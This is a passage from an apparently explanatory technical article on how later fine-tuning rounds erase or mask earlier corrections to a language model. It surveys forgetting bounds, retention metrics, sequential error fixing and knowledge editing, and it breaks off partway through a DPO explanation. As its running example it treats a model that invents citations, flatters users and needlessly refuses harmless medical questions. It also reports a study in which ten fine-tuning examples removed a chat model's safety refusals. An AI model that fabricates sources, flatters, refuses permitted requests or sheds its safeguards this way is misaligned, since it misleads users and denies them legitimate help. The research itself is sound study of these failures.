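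The outlook improves a lot when tasks come back. If the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, or if each round draws one at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. For random order the 2022 bound was about 9d/k at most, where d is the number of weights and k the number of rounds. With a billion weights, that guarantees nothing until after billions of rounds. Later work has removed the dependence on d:

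- *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves the first bound for random order that does not depend on the number of weights. It shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/k^(1/4). The paper also shows that forgetting can vanish in a long random sequence in which no task ever repeats.
- *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) reaches 1/k, the best rate possible for any method, by adding regularisation, which limits how far each round moves the weights.
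- Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, show that plain training reaches the same rate without regularisation when each task is a single equation. ChatGPT wrote the proof, building on an idea from Gemini, and the two researchers checked it. If all the inputs have length 1, the average squared error after k rounds is at most 3/k times the squared length of the shared solution.
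- Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, extend the rate to larger step sizes and apply it to forgetting in continual linear regression.

These results are consistent with the e^(−N/d) estimate, in which A fades as the rounds go on, because the two make different assumptions about the targets. In the random-direction example, every new target is independent of the others, so the weights that fit everything have to grow with each correction. The bound then multiplies 3/k by a number that grows about as fast as k, so it gives no useful guarantee. In the theorems, one fixed solution of limited size generates all the targets, so a later task also teaches the model something about the earlier ones. For the company, what matters is whether its corrections are instances of a common rule. Learning to admit ignorance about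 chemistry papers probably supports admitting ignorance about history papers, but learning to criticise a bad business plan may do little for either.

Corrections also probably don't arrive in anything like a random order, because developers train against the failures that the current model shows, and an earlier correction may have caused some of them. If the company's model refuses harmless medical questions because the citation round made it too cautious, the third round is partly a reaction to the first. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* argues that random orders closely describe sequences that nobody has arranged to do harm, and that such sequences are often realistic, but corrections are less independent than tasks in a random order. Unhelpful orders can do lasting damage even when all the tasks are compatible. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better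 Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) constructs a sequence after which the average forgetting is at least 1/8 − 1/(4d) for a model with d weights, or about 0.125 when d is 1,000.

### Long runs and real optimisers

All of these proofs depend on linear models or close relatives of them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) notes that the explicit guarantees assume linearity, and that extensions to neural networks typically assume infinite width. In a real network, the gradients change as the weights change, so an overlap measured at the start of a round can be wrong by the end.

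Su and Zhang fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and plain gradient descent, and tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. For small changes to the weights, a linear prediction of the margin worked very well, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. They then used it to make five preregistered predictions about which facts whole training runs would erase, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had tested the linear prediction.

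They had more success with the modest question of which facts are safe. For each fact, they compared the smallest margin during a trial run with a measure of how much the fact's sensitivity to weight changes shifted during that run. When the margin was larger than the shift, the fact survived in all 44,976 pairs of a fact and a training run. Only 31% of the facts they considered met this condition, and most of the others survived too. The tests lasted 40 or 80 steps, much shorter than a typical round.

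Their results also hold only for plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or a close variant. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight and moves along a running average of recent gradients instead of the current gradient. Su and Zhang found that under Adam, the effect of a small nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small language models, none larger than about 600 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of a sentence and then the topic of a news story. They broke down the updates in 13 of the runs and added up the effects over each run. The current gradients pushed the model back towards its old sentiment answers, while the past gradients stored in the running average pushed it away from them. In one Qwen run, the stored gradients raised the sentiment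 loss by 11.2 and the current gradients lowered it by 2.7.

The overlap rule still holds if we replace −η g_i with the step the optimiser actually took. The change in the old loss is then approximately the inner product of that step with the old example's gradient. Most of the large jumps in the old loss that Ruscio and colleagues sampled followed this version of the rule. But a company cannot predict forgetting from its new data alone, because the same examples in a different order, or with a different optimiser, can have a different effect on the old answers.

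In all 18 runs, the models gave less total probability to the old answers, but in 16 of them they got better at telling those answers apart. Some of the Pythia models no longer produced any correct sentiment labels, yet they ranked the right label above the wrong one for 63% to 81% of the sentences.

### The interference argument

People often argue that later rounds of training must damage earlier corrections, because all the corrections share one set of weights. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) complains that early explanations in terms of "interference" or "weight drift" were too imprecise to show how forgetting happens. The argument is easier to judge with its premises written out:

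1. Corrections made in different rounds share the same weights.
2. The loss in a later round takes no account of earlier corrections.
3. Later training therefore moves the outputs that earlier corrections produced.
4. It moves them far enough, and in the wrong direction, to undo those corrections.

Corrections always share weights when the company fine-tunes the whole model or keeps training a single LoRA adapter. They don't if the company keeps a separate adapter for each correction and switches on only one at a time. In sequential fine-tuning, the loss for a later correction by definition leaves out the earlier ones. Replay changes this by putting some of the old examples back into the loss.

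These two premises almost imply that earlier outputs change. In a linear model, an earlier output stays exactly the same only if the later update is perpendicular to its input, or if the model already fits the later data and there is no update. With billions of weights, an update would be exactly perpendicular only by coincidence. But the claim is very weak, because it holds even if an output changes by only a millionth.

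Whether an earlier correction survives therefore depends mostly on whether later updates move the outputs far enough in the wrong direction, which the set-up doesn't determine. The direction depends on the sign of the overlap. In the two-weight example, changing B's target from −1 to 1 reversed the push. How far is enough depends on the margin. The answer about weight loss flipped because its lead was only 0.07, and a correction trained to a wide margin could withstand the same push many times. The company would also need to know whether later rounds keep pushing in one direction, as they might if each makes the model more willing to answer, or whether the pushes partly cancel.

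The measured losses vary widely. When Jin and Ren fixed errors one after another without replay, their models lost between about 3% and 9% of their earlier correct answers. Yang and colleagues tested models on a set of school science questions, then trained each model on the ones it had got wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.7% of its earlier correct answers, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 48.7%. Both models used the same weights for old and new answers, and the training loss left out the old answers.

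## When a correction counts as forgotten

Yang and colleagues measured loss as the share of a model's previously correct answers that it got wrong after the new training. Other researchers compare average scores, and they do not all use the same earlier model as the baseline. So the same test results can show a loss of 15 points or 7.5, and a model with an unchanged average may now fail almost a tenth of the cases it used to pass.

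### Scores after each round

Suppose the company keeps a fixed set of test cases for each correction and runs every set it has at the end of each round. These are invented pass rates:

| Correction | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented citations | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| B: flattery | – | 90% | 85% |
| C: needless medical refusals | – | – | 92% |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer as the average change on earlier tasks between the end of their own round and the end of all training. With T rounds, and R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after round i, it is

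BWT = [ (R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

Here A changes by 70 − 95 = −25 points and B by 85 − 90 = −5, so backward transfer is −15 points. C does not count, because no round follows it.

The peak-to-final drop, from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), is a task's best score at the end of any earlier round minus its current score. A and B both peaked at the end of their own rounds, so their drops are 25 and 5 points. The average is 15, the same loss with the sign reversed.

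The two measures give different results when a later round first improves an earlier correction. Suppose A had scored 80% after round 1 and 95% after round 2, perhaps because learning to criticise weak essays also made the model more likely to admit that it had no source. With a final score of 70%, A's backward transfer is −10 points but its peak-to-final drop is 25 points. Averaged with B's, the losses are 7.5 and 15 points. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the peak because backward transfer leaves out any scores between the first and the last. The peak is also the fairer reference for users who had the 95% version.

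The peak is biased upward, though, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually above the true rate. If a model's true pass rate stays at 80% and each test uses 100 fresh cases, scores typically vary by about 4 points either way. The best of ten such scores averages about 86%, so after ten rounds the measure would show a loss of about 6 points on average in a model that had not changed.

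*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses a third reference point, the model just before the training under study. By this measure, A loses 10 points in round 3 of the table and B loses 5, an average of 7.5. A company that compares each new version only with the last one will see a run of small losses and may not notice that A is 25 points down.

None of these measures uses the score from before the correction, so they can't give retention, the share of the correction that remains. If the model passed 40% of the citation cases before round 1, that round added 55 points and 30 remain, a retention of 55%. If it already passed 65%, the round added 30 points and only 5 remain, a retention of 17%. Backward transfer is the same in both cases. The model that Bhandari and colleagues trained for harmlessness and then for helpfulness retained about two-thirds of its gain on the harmlessness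 pairs.

A model can also score well on forgetting by learning very little. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests, networks learned 20 tasks in turn, each on handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. One set-up gave each task its own small network, so later training could not erase earlier learning, but its average accuracy was only 56%, compared with 83% for a single network trained on all the data shuffled together. Chaudhry and colleagues call the inability to learn new material intransigence. They measure it as the difference in accuracy on the newest task between a model trained on all the data together and one trained in sequence. If joint training would have reached 96% on C, the company's third round has an intransigence of 4 points. The company could fully preserve its citation fix by training so lightly in the third round that the medical refusals continued.

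### Regressions behind a steady average

Suppose 90 of the 100 citation cases pass before the flattery round and 90 pass after it. The same ten cases may have failed both times, or eight cases may have broken while eight of the ten old failures started to pass. From the pass rate alone, we know only that there were at most ten regressions. If the model passed 50 cases both times, there could be up to 50 regressions.

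Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowledge should not be measured by averages, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Likewise, a chemist who used to get real citations and now gets invented ones gains nothing from better answers about medieval history. Harmon and colleagues therefore track each question separately and report the share that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right. They call the second share backward transfer, a term Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use for the net effect of both.

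One study compared almost 30 released models with the versions they were trained from, using 12 public tests. One was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. The estimated share of answers the model really knew rose slightly, from 69.7% to 71.3%, but 8.0% of the questions had gone from right to wrong and 8.9% from wrong to right. On mathematics the model lost 6.2% and gained 17.8%, while on a group of general-knowledge and reading questions it lost 23.4% and gained 5.1%.

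Across the comparisons, the share lost ranged from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, to 28.8% for OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics. These are losses of what the models learned in pretraining, so they do not measure how well a correction survives.

All of these figures include an adjustment for lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, the share it gets right by luck is then (1 − a)/(k − 1). They estimate how many lucky answers turn wrong after training as

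F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and subtract this from the raw share. For a model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly both before and after training, about 13.3% of the earlier answers were lucky and F_chance is 5.3%. Raw forgetting of 10% therefore becomes 4.7%.

The adjustment is probably too small. It multiplies the lucky answers by the model's overall error rate, which is 40% here. But a model that guessed at a question before training will often guess again, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. A model whose knowledge had not changed would therefore turn 10% of its answers from right to wrong by guessing afresh, and 4.7% would still look like forgetting after the adjustment. If all the questions had four options, this effect would account for about 4 of the 8.0 points that the Qwen model lost. The true figure would be smaller because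 real models do not guess evenly and often pick the same option each time.

Bhandari and colleagues point out that the adjustment also works only for multiple-choice tests. When a model chooses between two written answers, later training may weaken its preference for the better answer in some pairs without reversing it, while strengthening it in others.

The company's citation test is open-ended, so lucky guesses matter less, but chat models choose their words partly at random. Suppose each of the 100 cases passes 90% of the time, both before and after the flattery round. If the company runs each case once per version, then by chance about nine cases will pass before the round and fail after it, and about nine will do the reverse. So eight broken cases and eight repaired ones are not, by themselves, evidence of forgetting. The company can measure this noise by testing the same model twice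 and counting the cases that flip. It can then rerun any case that seems to have broken.

How much a model seems to have forgotten also depends on how the test questions are presented. Harmon and colleagues tested Qwen models that had received extra pretraining on computer code. When the questions were in a chat format, these models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they answered in code and the right answer was hard to find in it. The measured forgetting was much smaller when the models were first shown a few worked examples of the expected format. The researchers warn that a model may still be able to answer a question it now gets wrong if the question is asked differently.

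### Erased, weakened or masked

When a case that used to pass now fails, the later round may have erased the correction from the weights, and the company has to teach it again from the start. The round may instead have weakened the correction, so that the model still favours the right behaviour but by a smaller margin, and fails on harder cases. Or it may have masked the correction, which is still in the weights even though the usual prompt no longer brings it out.

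The savings measure helps identify erasure, because erased material should show no savings. Masking is sometimes visible in the probabilities, as in the Pythia models that had stopped producing sentiment labels but could still rank them.

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes an explanation for masking. A prompt rarely names its task, so a model has to infer the task from the wording. In Harmon and colleagues' summary of the hypothesis, fine-tuning skews this inference without erasing the model's abilities. After a round of training on essay feedback, for example, the company's model might treat a request for sources on an essay topic as a request to review the essay.

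One way to test the hypothesis is to reword the prompt so that the model infers the original task again. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kotha and colleagues showed that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Restoring a capability this way rules out erasure, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the capability was erased, because another prompt might have worked.

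Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used retraining to test how much a model retained after its accuracy fell. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer and four other attributes, and pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them. They fine-tuned it to answer questions first about those same people, then about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data. Within 150 steps of the second fine-tuning stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

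They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so a copy that had lost the facts in the test half could not relearn them from the retraining. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end recovered to 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

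The facts that survived came from pretraining, however. The first fine-tuning stage had taught the model only how to answer questions about them, and the next 150 steps seem to have undone that. Zheng and colleagues found that these steps moved the weights in nearly the same space as the first fine-tuning stage, while the later steps moved them in a very different one. A correction is more like that first stage than like the pretrained facts. The citation round teaches the company's model to respond differently when someone asks for sources, without teaching it any new papers, and the model may forget that kind of learning first.

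### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found a case in which lost facts came back without the model seeing them again. They also used invented biographies, and pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two groups of people. Each group had its own half of the possible answers to each question, so that, for example, everyone in the first group came from one set of cities and everyone in the second group from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

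Recall of the first group's facts collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no collapse, and recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

Their explanation builds on the overlap between examples. All questions about home towns look alike apart from the name, so the network's internal representations of them have a part in common. Let α be the size of that shared part, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. In a simplified network, training on the new facts moves the representation h of every old fact at the rate

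dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation, averaged over the new facts. All the old facts therefore move the same way, towards the half of the answers that the new people use, and the network ranks those answers above the right ones. The differences between one old fact and another barely change, so the information is still there.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales a representation to a fixed length. Suppose the part that identifies a particular fact has length 1 and the common shift, at right angles to it, has length 3. The combined length is √10, so rescaling shrinks the identifying part to about a third of its former size. This helps at first, because the new facts' identifying parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned to tell the new people apart, the shift becomes a hindrance,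 and further training on the same new facts shrinks it. The old facts then become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end.

Two experiments support this account. In the small transformer, Palit and colleagues subtracted the change in logits that all the old facts had in common, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers.

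Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training does not remove it. But when they removed the single largest direction from the update to each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back in this case too. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of the new facts, but it still recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on the new ones.

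If corrections behave like this, the measured loss will depend on when the company stops the third round, since a test in the middle of a collapse would give a much worse score than a later one. A peak-to-final drop calculated only at the ends of rounds would not show that difference. As the product facts show, continued training can't be relied on to bring back a masked correction. The evidence comes from recall of facts in one small pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues note that the recovery is probably weaker on real data than in their simplified network. They did not test anything like a correction, which changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests.

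### Masked corrections and masked failures

For users, a masked correction has failed just as an erased one has, but it may be much cheaper to repair.

Zheng and colleagues seem to show this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. They trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, wholly obedient identity, and it stopped refusing altogether. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals, and the refusal rate returned to about 99%.

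Ten examples are far fewer than the 100,000 or more that Zheng and colleagues say safety training typically uses, but this doesn't establish that the refusals had been there all along. Ten refusals might also teach a model with no safety training to refuse, and the result lacks that comparison. If they would, the quick recovery shows only that refusing is easy to learn. Before calling its citation fix masked, the company would need to compare how many examples the current model needs to get back to 95% with how many the model from before round 1 needs to get there. A model that refused everything would also score 100% on the refusal test, so a quick repair may bring back needless refusals as well.

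The citation round may also have taught the model to suppress its habit of inventing papers in ordinary chats without removing the habit from the weights. A later round could then bring the habit back even if its training data contained no invented papers. The first half of Zheng and colleagues' experiment supports this reading. Ten examples cannot teach a model to carry out a wide range of harmful requests, so that ability must have survived all the earlier safety training.

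It is weaker evidence for the company's case. The ability to write plausible titles will survive any correction, because citing real papers requires it. The important question is whether the tendency to cite invented papers also survives and could return when something else changes. There is some reason to expect this, because the habit probably comes from pretraining. It is not yet known whether later rounds unmask ordinary failures in this way.

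Before starting round 2, the company can look for signs of this by testing the citation fix in formats that the training did not cover, such as an unfinished essay that ends with the heading "References". If the model invents papers there, round 1 changed its behaviour in chats but left the habit in place elsewhere.

After round 3, the company can check whether the model is failing the same cases it failed before round 1. Suppose 60 of the 100 citation cases failed before round 1 and 30 fail now. If the current failures were spread evenly across the 100 cases, about 18 of them would be among the original 60. If 29 of them are, the old behaviour has probably come back, although some of those cases may be hard for any version of the model. The company can run this check only if it has kept the result of each case at every round, not just the average scores.

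## Fixing individual errors one after another

Researchers can most easily check whether a fix lasts when each round corrects specific wrong answers, because they can ask the model the same questions again after later rounds. For example, if a company's model cites a nonexistent paper on medieval trade, the company can train it on that question, then on the next few failures that users report, and then ask the first question again.

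A model whose errors are fixed one after another can lose earlier fixes, or it can lose abilities it had before any fix, such as summarising an email. A method that prevents one of these losses may do little to prevent the other.

### A stream of reported errors

In *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams* (2022), Lin, Wang and colleagues simulated a question-answering service in use. They trained BART-base, a small language model, on one dataset of questions about passages of text. They then gave it 100 batches of 64 questions, with a growing share from other datasets. After each batch, they trained it only on the questions it had just got wrong.

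They measured five things:

- the share of errors that the model answered correctly straight after training on them
- accuracy on the original dataset
- accuracy on the questions in all earlier batches
- the share of new questions that the model got right when they arrived
- accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds as those in the stream

Plain sequential fine-tuning fixed 97.4% of the errors immediately, but the model's accuracy on the original dataset fell from 80.3% to 66.2% by the end. It answered 77.7% of the questions from earlier batches correctly.

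That last figure also counts questions in the earlier batches that the model got right without training, so it only limits how many fixes the model can have lost. The model got 53.5% of the questions right when they first arrived and fixed nearly all the rest, so at some point it had answered almost 99% of them correctly. It later lost about 21 percentage points. Roughly half of the fixes survived if all of that loss fell on them, and every fix survived if it all fell on questions that the model had got right the first time.

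Lin and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the losses. These are final accuracies:

| Method | Questions from earlier batches | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No training on errors | 36.1% | 80.3% |
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 77.7% | 66.2% |
| Penalty on any change to the weights | 83.6% | 71.1% |
| Larger penalty on weights that mattered earlier | 85.7% | 68.6% |
| Replay of random examples | 86.5% | 78.1% |
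| Replay of the examples with the highest loss | 91.0% | 80.7% |
| One run on original data and errors together | 93.8% | 83.8% |

The penalties helped more with the earlier batches than with the original dataset. Replay helped with both, probably because it drew on both the original data and past errors. The best version of replay made a trial update on the new errors, then replayed the old examples on which the updated model had the highest loss. The single run on everything did better still, so the small model could hold both its original abilities and the fixes.

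Even the model with no protection against forgetting answered 48.9% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 31.3% for the model that never trained on its errors. The fixes therefore helped it answer new questions, despite the forgetting.

### One error at a time

Jin and Ren traced how fixing a model's answer to an exam question flipped an unrelated answer about losing weight. They also measured how this damage builds up, using BART0 (400 million parameters) and two versions of FLAN-T5 (780 million and 3 billion). For each fix, they trained the model, usually for 30 steps, on a single example it had got wrong. To measure earlier abilities, they tested the models on 3,600 examples, 100 from each of 36 tasks in the models' original training, and counted the answers that matched exactly.

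The models started with exact-match scores between 47% and 51%. The losses in the table are percentages of those scores, so the 3.3% loss for the smaller FLAN-T5 is about 1.6 percentage points.

| Model and what was trained | Fixes still correct after the sequence | Loss of earlier abilities after one fix | Loss of earlier abilities after the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, 400 million, all weights | 90.4% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
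| FLAN-T5, 780 million, all weights | 82.6% | 0.15% | 3.3% |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million, LoRA | 67.4% | 0.10% | 5.5% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion, LoRA | 78.3% | 0.03% | 4.4% |

More than 95% of the fixes worked immediately after training. By the end, BART0 had therefore lost at least 5% of its fixes, and the smaller FLAN-T5 with LoRA had lost at least 29%.

A single fix did almost no damage to FLAN-T5, but the damage added up over a sequence of fixes. Each fix probably adds more damage than the table suggests, because Jin and Ren used steps a tenth as large for the sequences. For the same reason, the small difference between BART0's two losses in score does not show that its forgetting levelled off. When they used the larger steps for a sequence on the smaller FLAN-T5 and trained all its weights, only 50.7% of the fixes still held at the end, and the model lost 24.9% of its earlier score.

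They also trained a second model to predict which old examples each fix would damage, and replayed those examples. In the smaller FLAN-T5 with all weights trained, this cut the loss of earlier abilities from 3.3% to 0.6%, but the share of fixes that held stayed at 82.6%. With LoRA, the loss fell from 5.5% to 0.3%, and the share of fixes that held rose only from 67.4% to 73.9%.

The replayed examples all came from the original tasks and not from earlier fixes, which probably explains the difference. If the company replays only general chat data in its third round, it may protect the model's general abilities but still lose the citation fix.

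### Rewriting facts in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a single fact by altering a few weights directly, without a normal training run. Each edit takes little compute, which allows much longer sequences of fixes.

Most editors treat one weight matrix in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer as a memory. When the text mentions a subject, such as Porto, the model produces a pattern of activations called a key. Multiplying the key by the matrix retrieves a value that affects what the model writes next. To change how the model completes "Porto is a twin city of", the editor first searches for a value that would make the model name the new city. It then calculates a small change to the matrix so that Porto's key retrieves that value.

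Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied such edits one at a time to GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of false statements, so the models could not have learned the answers beforehand. No subject appeared twice, so none of the losses came from a later edit contradicting an earlier one.

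ROME, an editor that changes one layer, made almost every new edit successfully at first, while the model slowly forgot earlier ones. Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample, the model abruptly forgot most of its edits. New edits also stopped working, and the model could no longer do general language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, the model forgot almost three times fewer edits than with ROME, and on GPT-J the abrupt forgetting came after about 1,400 edits.

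With constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each edit can move the weights, the model quickly forgot earlier edits and never held more than a handful. Gupta and colleagues found that its general abilities declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly.

Some of ROME's collapses had little to do with the length of the sequence. When Gupta and colleagues took the edit that had broken a model and applied it first to a fresh copy, the copy broke too. These edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did. The same test with MEMIT did not break the fresh copy, so MEMIT's collapse probably came from accumulated edits.

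### Results since 2024

Newer models have the same problem. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general abilities were stable in the early rounds, deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits, and had almost entirely collapsed by 2,000. In longer runs, general ability was close to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT, but lasted until about 8,000 with AlphaEdit, which tries to keep each change away from the directions that existing knowledge uses.

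They trace the collapse to changes in the strongest components of the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with its own strength. Keeping only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's general performance. Repeated edits gradually rotated these components until they were nearly at right angles to the originals.

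Zhang and colleagues then removed any part of each edit that affected the strongest mappings. With this filter, edited models kept about 86% of their general performance on average after 10,000 edits. MEMIT's success rate on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, rose from 0.08% to 83.45%.

On CounterFact, MEMIT without the filter still scored 62.3% after 10,000 edits, but this may overstate how many edits the model kept. If the score counts an edit as successful whenever the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, as in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, a model that produced nonsense would score about 50%. ZsRE has its own weakness. Gupta and colleagues found that after a successful edit in question form, a model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time when completing a sentence instead.

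The point at which editing fails also depends on whether edits are made one at a time or in batches. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits one at a time and found that AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Zhang and colleagues got it to about 8,000, but they solved 100 edits together in each round, so they had updated the weights only 80 times. The number of updates may therefore matter more than the number of facts.

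### Editing as if everything had arrived together

MEMIT works well when it makes thousands of edits in one calculation but fails when it makes the same edits in sequence. Liu and colleagues therefore derived a sequential update that, after each edit, gives the same weights as making all the edits so far in one calculation.

In the two-weight example, the smallest change that fitted correction B broke correction A. An editor with a record of A's input can instead leave the first weight alone and move the second from 0 to −2, which gives the weights that joint training would find. This change is larger, with a length of 2 instead of 1.6.

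The editor keeps the original weights and one matrix that summarizes all the earlier keys, so it does not have to store every earlier edit. The matrix stays the same size however many edits arrive. Plain sequential fine-tuning has no such compressed record of earlier rounds.

On Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate of edits was 98.8% after 1,000 edits, 95.7% after 5,000 and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits and 70.5% after all 10,000. On reworded prompts, the success rate was 54.4% after 1,000 edits and later fell to 49.0%. So the edits mostly survived, but about half of them never worked on a different phrasing.

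The result is identical to that of joint editing if the editor changes only one layer or if edits to different layers do not affect one another. With other editors, it can differ from the joint solution, though Liu and colleagues report that it still performs well.

Correcting errors together also matters within a single fix. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired code models that kept calling outdated versions of library functions. Each task required a whole program, and the models got an average of 85 to 293 tokens per task wrong or only narrowly right, counted over four phrasings of the prompt. Correcting these tokens one after another instead of together lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by 34.2 percentage points. The tokens relied on the same neurons, so each correction disturbed the earlier ones.

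Gu and colleagues began every repair from the original weights, so their results do not show whether a repaired program would stay fixed after the next one was repaired. *RESCUE* did repair circuits one after another with limited losses, but it made only five such repairs.

### Steady loss, levelling off or collapse

Accuracy on earlier edits usually falls slightly and gradually over a short sequence. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first of five edited facts fell from 55.0% to 53.5% after the other four edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a modest decline over five successive batches of edits to Qwen3, with no sharp drop. These results cannot show what happens later. At the same rate of loss, accuracy on the first fact in *KnowledgeSmith* would reach zero after about 150 edits, but the loss could slow down or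 speed up long before then.

Some tests show performance falling after only a few dozen edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured whether edited models could follow instructions, using an editor designed to make edits work under varied prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

With plain fine-tuning, forgetting keeps growing for as long as researchers have tracked it. Lin and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off by the end of their 100 batches. With the best kinds of replay, accuracy on both the original dataset and the earlier batches tended to be higher late in the stream than on average, so forgetting had at least stopped accumulating.

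Editors that ignore earlier edits usually break down at a threshold. Liu and colleagues explain part of this by proving upper bounds on the size of the edited weights. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for editors that ignore earlier ones, and logarithmically for editors that penalise changes to earlier edits. It stays constant for the joint-equivalent update.

These limits describe gradual drift, not sudden collapse. They assume that the keys, and the changes that new edits require, stay below a fixed size. Near a breakdown this assumption fails, because both can grow with the weights. An edit to a distorted layer may then need a bigger change, which distorts the layer further. In one GPT-J layer that Zhang and colleagues tracked, a measure of weight size rose from about 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only to 163 with their filter. *Revisiting Parameter-Based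 Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the directions in which a model is most easily damaged also shift as edits accumulate, so a simple linear law stops working.

The joint-equivalent update still forgets some edits despite the constant limit. On Qwen3, its success rate fell by an average of 0.8 points per 1,000 edits and was still falling after 10,000. The loss was slow and steady, though, and general abilities barely changed.

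The company can't use these numbers to predict when its own model would break down. Each of its rounds trains on thousands of examples of one kind of behaviour, usually in small steps spread over many layers, whereas an editing method inserts one fact by changing a few layers. The company's training is closer to the plain fine-tuning studied by Lin and colleagues and by Jin and Ren, in which the losses were gradual. But those studies used much smaller models than current chat models, and they corrected individual answers, not habits such as admitting to having no source.

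The editing results show that success over many fixes is weak evidence that the next ones will work. The Llama 3 model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment looked stable for almost 1,000 edits. A measure of how far its strongest mappings had drifted as a group dropped sharply only after about 1,500 edits, when performance was already falling fast. Testing old fixes and general abilities directly after every round would have detected the decline sooner.

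## Training one behaviour after another

A habit is harder to check than a corrected answer. The company wants its model to admit when it has no source, whatever the subject, and nobody can test it on every question after each round. In the experiments closest to the company's situation, researchers train a chat model on one broad kind of behaviour, then on another, and then test the first behaviour again on examples that neither round used. Most of these experiments use DPO.

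### How DPO trains a preference

In a DPO example for the flattery round, the prompt might be a weak essay, the preferred answer a frank review and the rejected answer a glowing one. Write π(w) and π(l) for the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and π_ref for the same probabilities in a frozen copy of the model, called the reference. DPO calculates

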